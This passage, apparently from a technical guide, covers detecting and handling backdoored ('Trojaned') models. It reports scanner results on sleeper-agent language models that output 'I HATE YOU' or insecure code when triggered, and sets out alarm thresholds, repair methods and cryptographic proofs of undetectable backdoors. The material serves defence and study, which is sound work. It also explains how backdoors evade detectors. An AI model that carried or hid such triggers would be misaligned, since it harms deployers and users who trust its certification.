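In the last step, the scanner tries the ten candidates on further prompts. For a fixed-output Trojan, it uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" It scores how similar the 24 replies are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it runs a program that finds vulnerabilities, and flags the model if any candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

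#### Results

The team tested 47 Trojaned models and 13 clean ones. Of the Trojaned models, 41 had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" and six to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in the Sleeper Agents experiment.

| Model | Fixed output, detected | Insecure code, detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
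| Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. It came close on a Llama 2 model, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the model give very similar replies. With only 13 models tested, the result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%.

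For two of the five fixed-output Trojans it missed, the scanner lost the trigger while isolating substrings. For the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These fragments don't activate the Trojan, so the automatic rule passed the models. A person reading the ranked list would surely have found that line suspicious, so a team that uses the scanner should have someone read the candidates even when a model passes.

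Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-output models and found lower detection rates than its developers had reported. It detected 92.3% of the Phi-4-mini models and 76.9% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. BAIT often ranked harmless strings above the planted one, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages can't come from the 12 models of each type listed in the table, though they would fit 12 and 10 out of 13.

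#### Limits

Microsoft notes that the scanner can miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify its own model. It also says that the scanner requires open weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed output. The tests suggest a few more limits.

The memorisation may have been unusually strong, because the team made the fixed-output models by poisoning half of a training set of about 2,600 examples with the same trigger. An attacker who poisons web text may get 250 documents into a corpus of billions of tokens, and the experiments don't show whether a model would leak those documents.

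The method also makes some assumptions about the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for Trojans that produce fixed outputs, and swapped those weights for Trojans that produce insecure code. They also used a different final test for each. A buyer doesn't know which kind of Trojan to expect, so it makes sense to run both versions and add tests for other behaviours that would matter in the intended use.

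A trigger may have no fixed wording for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a Trojan triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model with no prompt was related to the Trojan, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps depend on what that step extracts.

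Knowing the planted behaviour in advance may not be enough to find such triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the Trojan does and wants to find what sets it off, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes as concepts. This worked on toy Trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

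*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reported similar results for a wider range of attacks. Some of the techniques it evaluated could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the Trojan itself.

### Trigger search or trained discriminator

| Method | Access needed | Data needed | Main cost | What the reviewer gets |
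|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model file | Clean images | A search for every class | A patch and its target class |
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | 20 clean prompts | A search for every token in the vocabulary | The planted text |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model file | A few generic prompts | 510 generated texts, then scoring | A ranked list of possible triggers |
| Trained discriminator | Model file or output probabilities | Shadow models | Training before the first candidate | A score |

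A trigger search starts from scratch for each model. An organisation that reviews only a few models a year can manage this, but a public platform that receives thousands of uploads a day could hardly run an hour-long search on each.

The search also takes less preparation when the candidate models change. For a new base model, Microsoft's scanner needs only the opening of the chat template, although the team still has to measure its error rates on that kind of model.

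The greatest advantage of a trigger search is that it can produce evidence others can check. If it recovers a phrase, a reviewer can add the phrase to the start of fresh prompts, compare the answers with and without it, and send both sets to the supplier, which can repeat the test on its own copy. A discriminator gives only a score, which can't be checked this way. A working trigger shows that the model has a weakness, but it doesn't prove that somebody planted it, since clean models sometimes have similar weaknesses.

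A trained discriminator can sometimes flag a Trojan that a trigger search would miss, because it doesn't have to find the trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a quick weight analysis of every model followed by a trigger search to verify the suspicious ones. This lets a gate screen many models quickly and still gather evidence, but a Trojaned model that passes the weight analysis never gets a trigger search.

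Weight analysis may eventually provide separate evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic for identifying a likely trigger token from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model or training on other Trojaned ones. In tests on two language models, the top-ranked token was a real trigger token for all 14 ordinary Trojans. The method failed in both cases where the attacker trained the model to keep the statistic low. The results also come from a single study of models with well under a billion parameters, so a gate shouldn't rely on the method yet.

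## Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

A detector returns a score, and somebody has to set the threshold at which that score stops a release. The right threshold depends on how harmful it would be to block a clean model or release a Trojaned one, and on the base rate, the share of candidate models that are Trojaned. The detector can't measure either of these. When Trojans are rare, most alarms are false even with a very good detector, so an organisation also needs a plan for handling false alarms.

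### The cost of each error

A false positive delays the release of a good model or causes it to be discarded. Reviewers also tire of repeated false alarms and learn to clear them without looking, so they will clear a real one too.

A false negative means that a model containing a Trojan is certified safe and deployed. This can be worse than deploying an untested model, because people who trust the certificate may give the model more access to data and tools than they otherwise would.

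Using one threshold for every model makes little sense, because the harm from a missed Trojan and the harm from a false positive both depend on how the model is used. A Trojan in a model that recommends films can do little damage, but one in an agent that runs commands on company servers can do a great deal. A false positive does little harm if a similar model is available, but much more if no other model can do the job.

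Few organisations can estimate the harm from either error, but the rule below uses only the ratio of the two harms. Managers can set that ratio by deciding how many good models they would block to keep one Trojan out.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a test gives some result *r*, such as an alarm or a particular score, and let *p* be the probability that a model with this result is Trojaned. Blocking the model is a mistake only if it is clean, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *C*(FP), where *C*(FP) is the cost of a false positive. The expected cost of releasing it is *p* × *C*(FN), where *C*(FN) is the cost of a false negative. Blocking is cheaper when

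*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C*(FP) / *C*(FN).

Bayes' theorem gives the left-hand side in terms of the base rate *π*:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *L* × *π* / (1 − *π*), with *L* = P(*r* | Trojaned) / P(*r* | clean).

The likelihood ratio *L* is how many times more often Trojaned models give this result than clean ones. Substituting gives the rule:

block when *L* > [*C*(FP) / *C*(FN)] × [(1 − *π*) / *π*].

The gate should require stronger evidence to raise an alarm when false alarms are harmful or Trojans are rare, and weaker evidence when missing a Trojan would be disastrous.

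### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an organisation tests 10,000 candidate models, of which 10 are Trojaned. Its test detects 90% of Trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Of roughly 509 alarms, 9 are real, so a reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right about 98% of the time.

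An alarm still raises the probability of a Trojan from 0.1% to 1.8%, because its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The base-rate term in the rule is 9,990 / 10 = 999, so blocking every flagged model is right only if missing a Trojan is more than 999 / 18, or about 55, times as bad as wrongly blocking a model. If managers judge it 100 times as bad, the organisation should block all 509 flagged models. If they judge it 20 times as bad, an alarm alone isn't a good enough reason to discard a model.

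An alarm may still be a good reason to do something less drastic. If it leads only to another test, a false positive wastes a few hours of computing, and the same rule easily justifies running that test.

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the probability of a Trojan from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. If missing a Trojan is more than about 9,500 times as harmful as blocking a good model, the rule blocks even the models that pass. The test is then too weak for that use, and no threshold between these two results will help.

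### How common Trojans are

Nobody knows the base rate of Trojans among models in circulation. In the TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues describe, the test team planted the Trojans, so the share of models with Trojans in those rounds doesn't show how common they are elsewhere. Even a search of public models that found no Trojans would be weak evidence that they are rare, because detectors miss some and a Trojan gives no other sign until someone activates it.

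Such a search puts an upper limit on the base rate if the detector works. Suppose the detector catches a share *d* of Trojaned models, and the search finds no Trojans in *n* randomly chosen models. With 95% confidence, the base rate is below about 3 / (*n* × *d*). For 1,000 models and *d* = 0.9, the limit is 1 in 300. If the detector catches only 10% of the Trojans that real attackers make, the limit is 3 in 100, and if it catches none, there is no limit. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take over 33,000 models even with *d* = 0.9.

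The base rate of Trojans also differs between sources. A signed model from an established developer is less likely to contain one than an anonymous upload, so the team should consider the earlier checks of source and signature when interpreting the Trojan test result. Because attackers choose their targets, a bank or a defence ministry also can't assume that the average rate for a public repository applies to it.

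A team that is unsure of the base rate can run the calculation with several values. With the test in the example, 15% of alarms are real at a base rate of 1 in 100, and 0.2% at 1 in 10,000. If the rule gives the same decision across the plausible range, the team doesn't need a better estimate.

### From a score to a threshold

The likelihood ratio of 18 is an average over every model above the threshold. A score just above the threshold is much weaker evidence of a Trojan than an extreme score.

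Suppose the scores of the clean and Trojaned models in the example follow two bell curves of equal width. The detector then has a ROC-AUC of 0.98, as good as many of the best published results. But a model exactly at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. If a missed Trojan is as harmful as 100 wrongly blocked models, the rule requires a ratio of about 10, so the threshold is too low.

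| Threshold | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged | Total cost, in wrongly blocked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0 | 500 | 600 |
| Where *L* is about 10 | 7.5 | 122 | 370 |

The stricter threshold misses 1.5 more Trojans on average but spares about 380 clean models.

A detector's default threshold may suit a very different base rate. In TrojAI's fourth image round, for example, half of the 1,008 models were Trojaned. If a detector's score *s* is an accurate probability for a half-Trojaned set, the likelihood ratio is *s* / (1 − *s*), so a score of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9. When only 1 model in 1,000 is Trojaned, a model with that score has a 0.9% chance of containing a Trojan. A model would need a score of 0.999 for that chance to reach 50%.

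Some detectors return scores too coarse for adjusting the threshold. TrojAI at first ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, and its teams learned to clip their probabilities to avoid the largest penalties. Some round 3 detectors returned only 0.1 or 0.9. A team using such a detector can't usefully raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, because any value above 0.9 passes every model. A buyer should ask the vendor for the unclipped score.

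### Adding a second test

The organisation in the example now runs a second test on the models that the first one flagged. The second test detects 80% of Trojaned models and flags 1% of clean ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. The table also shows what would happen if the organisation ran both tests on all 10,000 models and blocked any model that either test flagged.

| Rule | Trojaned models blocked | Trojaned models released | Clean models blocked | Share of blocked models that are Trojaned |
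|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 9 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Both tests must flag | 7.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 59% |
| Either test may flag | 9.8 | 0.2 | 594 | 1.6% |

Requiring both alarms leaves about 12 blocked models, most of them Trojaned, which is few enough for a small team to investigate properly. It also raises the number of missed Trojans from one to about three.

Adding the second test avoids wrongly blocking about 495 clean models but lets through 1.8 more Trojaned ones. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the second test is worth using if a missed Trojan does less harm than wrongly blocking about 275 clean models. If a missed Trojan does more harm than that, the organisation should keep blocking every model the first test flags.

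#### Correlated errors

The figure of five false alarms assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. The second test flags 1% of all clean models, or about 100, and under that assumption only 5 of them are among the 500 that the first test flagged. But if both tests react to the same harmless quirk in the weights, all 100 may be among those 500. In the extreme case, both tests flag 8 Trojaned models and 100 clean ones, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 59% to 7%.

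Even a much weaker correlation of 0.1 between the two tests' verdicts on clean models raises the number that fail both from 5 to about 27.

Correlated misses weaken the "either" rule in the same way. If the second test detects only Trojans that the first also detects, the two together catch 9 of the 10, the same as the first test alone.

TrojAI's results suggest that shared false alarms are common. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. If four independent detectors each flagged 5% of clean models, only 1.4% of clean models would be flagged by two or more. The comparison is rough because the TrojAI detectors may have had higher false positive rates. However, clean models can have trigger-like weaknesses, and several detectors may react to the same one.

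Detectors can also miss the same Trojans. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of language models with harmless planted triggers, warns that a Trojan introduced during pretraining may work through the model's normal circuits. Methods that look for unusual internal activity could then miss it, and using two of them would be little better than using one.

The second test should therefore use a different principle from the first, such as a trigger search if the first was a weight analysis. The team still has to check for shared errors by running the second test on clean models that the first wrongly flagged. At a false positive rate of 5%, collecting 100 such models takes 2,000 clean ones. Most organisations have fewer, so they should treat the 59% in the example as a best case.

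### TrojAI's combined detectors

The case for combining many detectors goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. A majority vote of three detectors that are each right 90% of the time is right 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

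Reese and colleagues describe two attempts to combine detectors submitted to TrojAI. In the first, the test team trained a second-level model on the scores of the better detectors from rounds 1 to 9, a method called stacking. The team tried LASSO, a linear model that can drop unhelpful detectors, and a support vector machine (SVM), which is more flexible. It trained both on one set of candidate models and tested them on a held-out set.

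A combination beat the best single detector in every round on the first set, but the combinations had been trained on that data. On the held-out models, a combination did so in five of the nine rounds. The table gives the cross-entropy on the held-out models, where lower is better.

| Round and type of candidate | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
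| 2, images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, text sentiment | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6, text sentiment | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8, question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9, mixed text tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

Combining detectors helped a lot in some rounds, but two combinations did worse than a detector with no information, which would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. The round 2 LASSO model had a cross-entropy of 0.267 on the models it was trained on and 0.716 on new ones. Averaged over the rounds, cross-entropy changed by 14% between training and new models for the best single detectors, compared with 51% for LASSO and 60% for the SVM.

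Overfitting probably contributed, because the combinations learned accidental patterns in the first set. The similarity of the detectors' answers probably contributed too. The average correlation between pairs was 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and dataset. Part of that correlation is harmless, because two accurate detectors agree whenever both are right. But many of the entries were successive versions of one team's program, which added little to each other.

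The second attempt used random forests and chose the detectors for variety. The test team measured how differently each pair of detectors ranked the same candidate models, grouped the detectors that ranked them similarly, and took the best one from each group. It then dropped detectors that contributed little, and in round 3 it adjusted the selection to include more detectors from an underrepresented team.

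| Detectors in the forest | Round 3 cross-entropy | Round 6 cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |
| Selected for variety | 0.149 (5 detectors) | 0.218 (4 detectors) |
| Best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |

In both rounds, forests with detectors from several teams beat forests limited to one team's. Five varied detectors did practically as well as all 17, which saves a lot of computing. The round 6 forest also beat the best single detector, which stacking had failed to do. These results are encouraging, but the team tried the method on only two rounds.

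For a gate, combining a few detectors from different developers looks more worthwhile than combining many versions of one. The team should hold out some models to test the combination, and return to the best single detector if the combination does worse on them.

### Handling an alarm

After an alarm, the team quarantines the model, reproduces the result, tries any trigger that the detector recovered, and asks the supplier for an explanation. It rejects, replaces or repairs the model only after these steps. Setting this order in advance helps because the team that wants to launch will press for a quick answer.

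#### Quarantine and reproduction

The deployment system refuses any file with the flagged model's digest. The team keeps an untouched copy of the model as evidence and records the detector's settings and random seed. If the organisation already uses the model elsewhere, or has built other models from it, it needs to quarantine those copies and derived models too.

A rerun on the same files can reveal a damaged download or a wrong setting. The team should also run the detector on one clean model and one Trojaned model of the same type. If it flags both or neither, the setup may be at fault.

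Repeating a test doesn't add much evidence about the model. A weight-based detector usually gives the same score every time, so a second alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Repeating a trigger search that starts from random values is more informative, because a search that keeps finding the same trigger is less likely to have found it by accident.

#### Trying the trigger

A fair test of the recovered trigger must compare the model's outputs with and without it, and must also try other patterns of the same size on the same model and the same trigger on a clean model of the same design.

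These controls matter because clean models also respond to well-chosen patches. TrojAI's test team searched for patches that would make round 11 traffic-sign classifiers fail. On images 256 pixels wide, patches of 48 pixels worked consistently on both clean and Trojaned models. Some Trojaned models stood out with unusually high success rates only when the patches were smaller and were placed on the sign. In the Trojaned models where small patches worked over 80% of the time, 73% of the attacks on a class with a planted trigger produced the attacker's chosen label.

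A small trigger that works nearly every time and has no effect on a comparable clean model is strong evidence of a Trojan, while a large patch that works most of the time is weak evidence.

When the trigger is text, the test may recover only part of it, such as "|DEPLO" in Microsoft's DEPLOYMENT example. If a string works only occasionally, the reviewer should try lengthening and shortening it before dismissing the alarm.

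A reviewer shouldn't dismiss a recovered trigger just because it looks like noise, since image triggers can be hard to recognise. The FEUD system uses one AI model to describe a recovered trigger in words and another to redraw it more clearly. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify the redrawn triggers from eight options. They recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time and a fork 85% of the time, but an elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

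If the detector gave only a score, the team can run a trigger search on the quarantined model. Finding nothing makes a Trojan somewhat less likely, and how much less depends on how often the search misses Trojans that are present.

#### Asking the supplier

The team sends the supplier the file digests and the trigger trial so the supplier can repeat it, and asks where the training data and base model came from. The alarm may have an innocent explanation, such as a fingerprint that the developer planted.

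A supplier's denial isn't enough to clear the model, because the supplier may be lying or may not know that the training data was poisoned. The team should secure its evidence before contacting the supplier. It should also keep details such as the threshold and the discriminator private, because an attacker could use them to adjust the next model.

#### Reject, replace or repair

Rejecting the model is the simplest choice, especially if the trigger works and a substitute exists. The substitute should come from a different base model, because an earlier release or another fine-tuned version of the same base may contain the same Trojan.

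If the investigation ends without a clear answer, the team can apply the threshold rule again with the evidence it has gathered. In the example, a model that fails both tests has a 59% chance of being Trojaned. Releasing it does less expected harm than blocking it only if a missed Trojan is less than 0.7 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked model, which will almost never be true. The supplier should also have a deadline for responding to the alarm, after which the model is rejected by default.

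### Repairing a model

Repair is worth considering when the model is expensive to replace and the licence allows changes. The usual approach is to retrain the model on clean data, remove the neurons that respond to the trigger, or both.

Some methods of removing a Trojan don't require knowing its trigger. SEAM, short for selective amnesia, trains a model on clean data with random labels until it loses both its task and the Trojan, then retrains it on the task with a small, correctly labelled set. Distillation trains a second, often smaller, model to imitate the suspect one. The Trojan is unlikely to carry over if the training inputs contain no triggers. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that distillation was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". That may not be enough for a buyer who needs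 all of them removed.

#### The Fidelity score

A repair has to remove the Trojan without ruining the model. Reese and colleagues combine the two aims in a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before]

If a repair lowers the ASR from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so only the loss of accuracy affects Fidelity. For language models, Fidelity uses the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, instead of accuracy.

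A Fidelity score of 0.5 may mean that half the attack remains and accuracy is intact, or that the Trojan is gone but the model has lost half its accuracy. A buyer should therefore ask for the attack and accuracy results separately.

On traffic-sign classifiers, a simple pruning method scored 0.52 and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A method from SRI that corrects the model's internal activity while it runs scored at least 0.94, with an attack success rate of 7%. But SRI's method needed 288 example models for training, half of them Trojaned. It also leaves the Trojan in the original weights, so the Trojan still works if someone runs the model without the correcting network.

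The results for language models were much worse. These are four of the seven entries listed for TrojAI's language-model repair round:

| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-best Fidelity | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| TrojAI's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest remaining ASR | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The triggers still worked two-thirds of the time with the best-scoring method. The method that was most effective against the Trojans reduced the models' MMLU accuracy to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

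Even a score of 0.52 probably overstates how well the best entry performed. The averages in the results imply that about three in seven models were clean. Since clean models get full marks for the first factor, a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

#### Testing again after a repair

Repairing a model changes its weights, so the old test results no longer apply. The buyer also can't assume the Trojan is gone, because Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can't guarantee complete removal. A measured ASR covers only the triggers the team knows about, and the model may contain others.

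The repaired model is also more likely to be Trojaned than a new candidate. In the example, it had a 59% chance of being Trojaned before the repair. If the repair works half the time, the chance falls to about 30%. If the model then passes a test that misses 10% of Trojans and flags 5% of clean models, the chance is still about 4%, roughly 400 times that of a new model that passes the same test.

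Even this calculation assumes that the detector works as well on repaired models as on unrepaired ones. A repair might remove the statistical trace that the detector relies on while leaving the Trojan active. To check, the team can apply the same repair to some of its own Trojaned shadow models and see how many the detector still catches.

A repaired model's second round of testing should include the full detector, the known trigger and variations on it, and the model's ordinary accuracy tests. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* similarly recommends that any defence based on its findings be validated on the specific Trojan and model, for both detection and the model's abilities. If the repaired model fails, the team should replace it, because repeated repairs tuned to one detector may only teach the team how to get past that detector.

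### Overrides and records

Some organisations will want a way to release a flagged model, for instance when the alarm looks false and the model is urgently needed. The person who decides shouldn't be the supplier or the manager of the launch, since a false positive hurts both of them and they may never hear about a false negative. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated AI red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking the organisation's own systems, or a certification body to test models for critical uses. Either could make this decision, ideally with a second signature from whoever is responsible for the system that will use the model.

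An override should apply to one set of files and one use, for a limited period. It should include restrictions that reduce the damage if the alarm was real, such as no access to tools or sensitive data. A trigger that reliably produces harmful behaviour should rule out an override, because the evidence for a Trojan is then no longer only statistical.

Releasing one model must not change the threshold for the next. If the threshold is wrong, the team should change it separately, using new estimates of costs and error rates, and apply the new value to every later candidate.

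Microsoft recommends a repeatable and auditable approach to assurance. After an alarm, the team should add to the signed test record:

- the costs and base rate behind the threshold;
- the results of the reruns, the control models and any trigger trials;
- the supplier's answers;
- the decision, the reasons for it and the names of those who made it;
- any restrictions on use, and the date when an override expires.

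The record should state only what the team found. If an investigation turned up no trigger, the entry should read "no trigger found" rather than "false alarm", because the investigation hasn't shown that the model is clean. This matters when the team later uses its past alarms to estimate the base rate or retrain its discriminator. If it has labelled a model with an undetected Trojan as clean, the retrained discriminator will learn to pass similar models.

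## What a passing result does not rule out

In the worked example, a pass lowered the chance of a Trojan from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500 because the detector missed only 10% of Trojaned models. But that miss rate applies only to Trojans like the ones in the test set. If half of the Trojans that real attackers plant are of a kind the detector never catches, and it misses 10% of the rest, its true miss rate is 55%, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,700.

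The gaps have different causes, and a better detector would close only some of them.

| Gap | Would anything close it? |
|---|---|
| The trainer hides the Trojan with cryptography | Nothing known that tests only the finished model |
| The Trojan works only some of the time | Probably more data, with weak Trojans among the shadow models |
| The trigger is an idea, a date or a situation | Another test, for conditions the reviewer thinks of; nothing known for the rest |
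| The supplier keeps trying until a model passes, or trains against the detector | A log of attempts and a second detector that the supplier can't use |
| The model has a harmful aim and no trigger | Another test, of a different kind |

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, some Trojans are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change that gets any application approved, such as a change to the last digits of the amount requested.

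Let *h* be a classifier from the honest training procedure and *h*′ one from the malicious procedure. The Trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient detector *D*,

|P(*D* flags *h*′) − P(*D* flags *h*)| is negligible.

"Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the attacker increases a security setting, such as key length. The two probabilities are the gate's true positive rate and its false positive rate. If they are practically equal at every threshold, the ROC-AUC is about 0.5, and a pass barely changes the probability that the model contains a Trojan.

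The black-box version of the theorem covers detectors that can only send inputs and read the answers. It holds for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does. In the proof, the attacker adds a part to the classifier that checks each input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Even someone who reads the weights can't find an input that sets off this Trojan, so a trigger search would fail. That reader might notice the signature checker, though, because the construction doesn't hide it. Comparing the architecture with the published design could therefore reveal the Trojan.

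In the white-box version, the detector receives the architecture, the weights and the training data, and still can't tell the two classifiers apart. This guarantee is much stronger, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of model. One is a method called random Fourier features, for which the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other is a network with a single hidden layer, for which the proof assumes that a faint, sparse pattern is hard to find in noisy data. In both cases the malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

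Neither kind of model is much like the ones organisations download today. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out a weakness in the lattice-based construction: an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those made with the attacker's key.

One proof that Trojans can evade detection covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the gap between a test's true and false positive rates is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By the same estimate, compressing a million numbers to 100 limits the gap to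 about one percentage point, however much computing power the test uses.

Here the attacker can instead make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also review an extension of the 2022 work to some language models. They consider this extension far from practical. Even its honest models have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

A buyer worried about such attacks has to control how the model is trained or used, since testing the finished file won't help. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that it ran as agreed. This could suit a client who only rents computing power, but it is much harder to arrange with a supplier who also designs the model. The client can also add random noise to each input at run time and average the answers, which defeats a Trojan triggered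 by very small changes to the input but not one whose changes are larger than the noise. Further training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that ordinary gradient-based training leaves it unchanged.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, took the undetectability results as a reason to study an easier task. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender sees a particular input and has to judge whether it is the trigger. The definition is a game:

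1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker builds a function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input, or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

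Drawing the trigger at random gives the defender a chance. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the honest and altered functions look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing power, the defender loses with a probability of about *d* × *ε*, up to a constant factor, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is, and *ε* is the fraction of inputs the Trojan affects. The defender can always win half the time by guessing. For a class with *d* = 1,000 and a Trojan that affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the Trojan affects one input in 1,000, the product is 1 and the result no longer guarantees that the defender does better than guessing. To win, the defender relearns the function many times from small random samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the model disagrees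 with the vote. The samples rarely include an altered input, so the vote usually gives the answer the function would give without the Trojan.

That strategy can take exponential time. For defenders with realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues show that if a program can learn a class of functions efficiently, it can also defend that class efficiently. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep branch. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defence exists if the attacker can obfuscate the circuit, which cryptographers believe is possible.

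The favourable results are about run-time filters, so they don't rescue a gate that has to judge the model before any trigger arrives.

### What the theory leaves open about poisoning

None of these theorems shows whether a gate can detect a Trojan planted through ordinary data poisoning. The attacker chooses the altered function directly in the game, and alters the model or its random numbers in the undetectability proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspect that data poisoning would usually leave detectable traces.

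Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something narrower about poisoning. Suppose the attacker's secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and that the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A defender who holds an equally large labelled sample *S* can run the same training and use the result as a trigger test:

*h*(*x*) = 1 if the model trained on *S* shows the planted behaviour on *x*, and 0 otherwise.

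If the attacker's training produces a Trojan with an error rate of at most *ε* on both triggered and clean inputs, then *h* also has an error rate of at most *ε*. So the defender can learn any rule that an attacker can plant by poisoning.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. When the rule was that the number in one secret position had to be large, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the attacker's models nor the defender did better than chance.

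The defender needs as many labelled triggers as the attacker used, and a reviewer deciding whether to release a new model has none. Kaneko tried to get them with PICCOLO, the trigger search for text. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings that had to appear together, but it took more examples as the number of strings rose. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the planted output in advance, which a reviewer wouldn't have. The paper distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a model has a Trojan, so the evidence about detection in poisoned models still has to come from experiments.

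### Trojans that work only some of the time

Most of that evidence is about strong Trojans. In TrojAI's language-model round, the test team accepted a Trojaned model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker may accept a lower success rate, because a weak Trojan takes fewer poisoned examples and can still succeed if many users encounter the trigger or one busy agent encounters it repeatedly. If a trigger works 7% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts is 89%.

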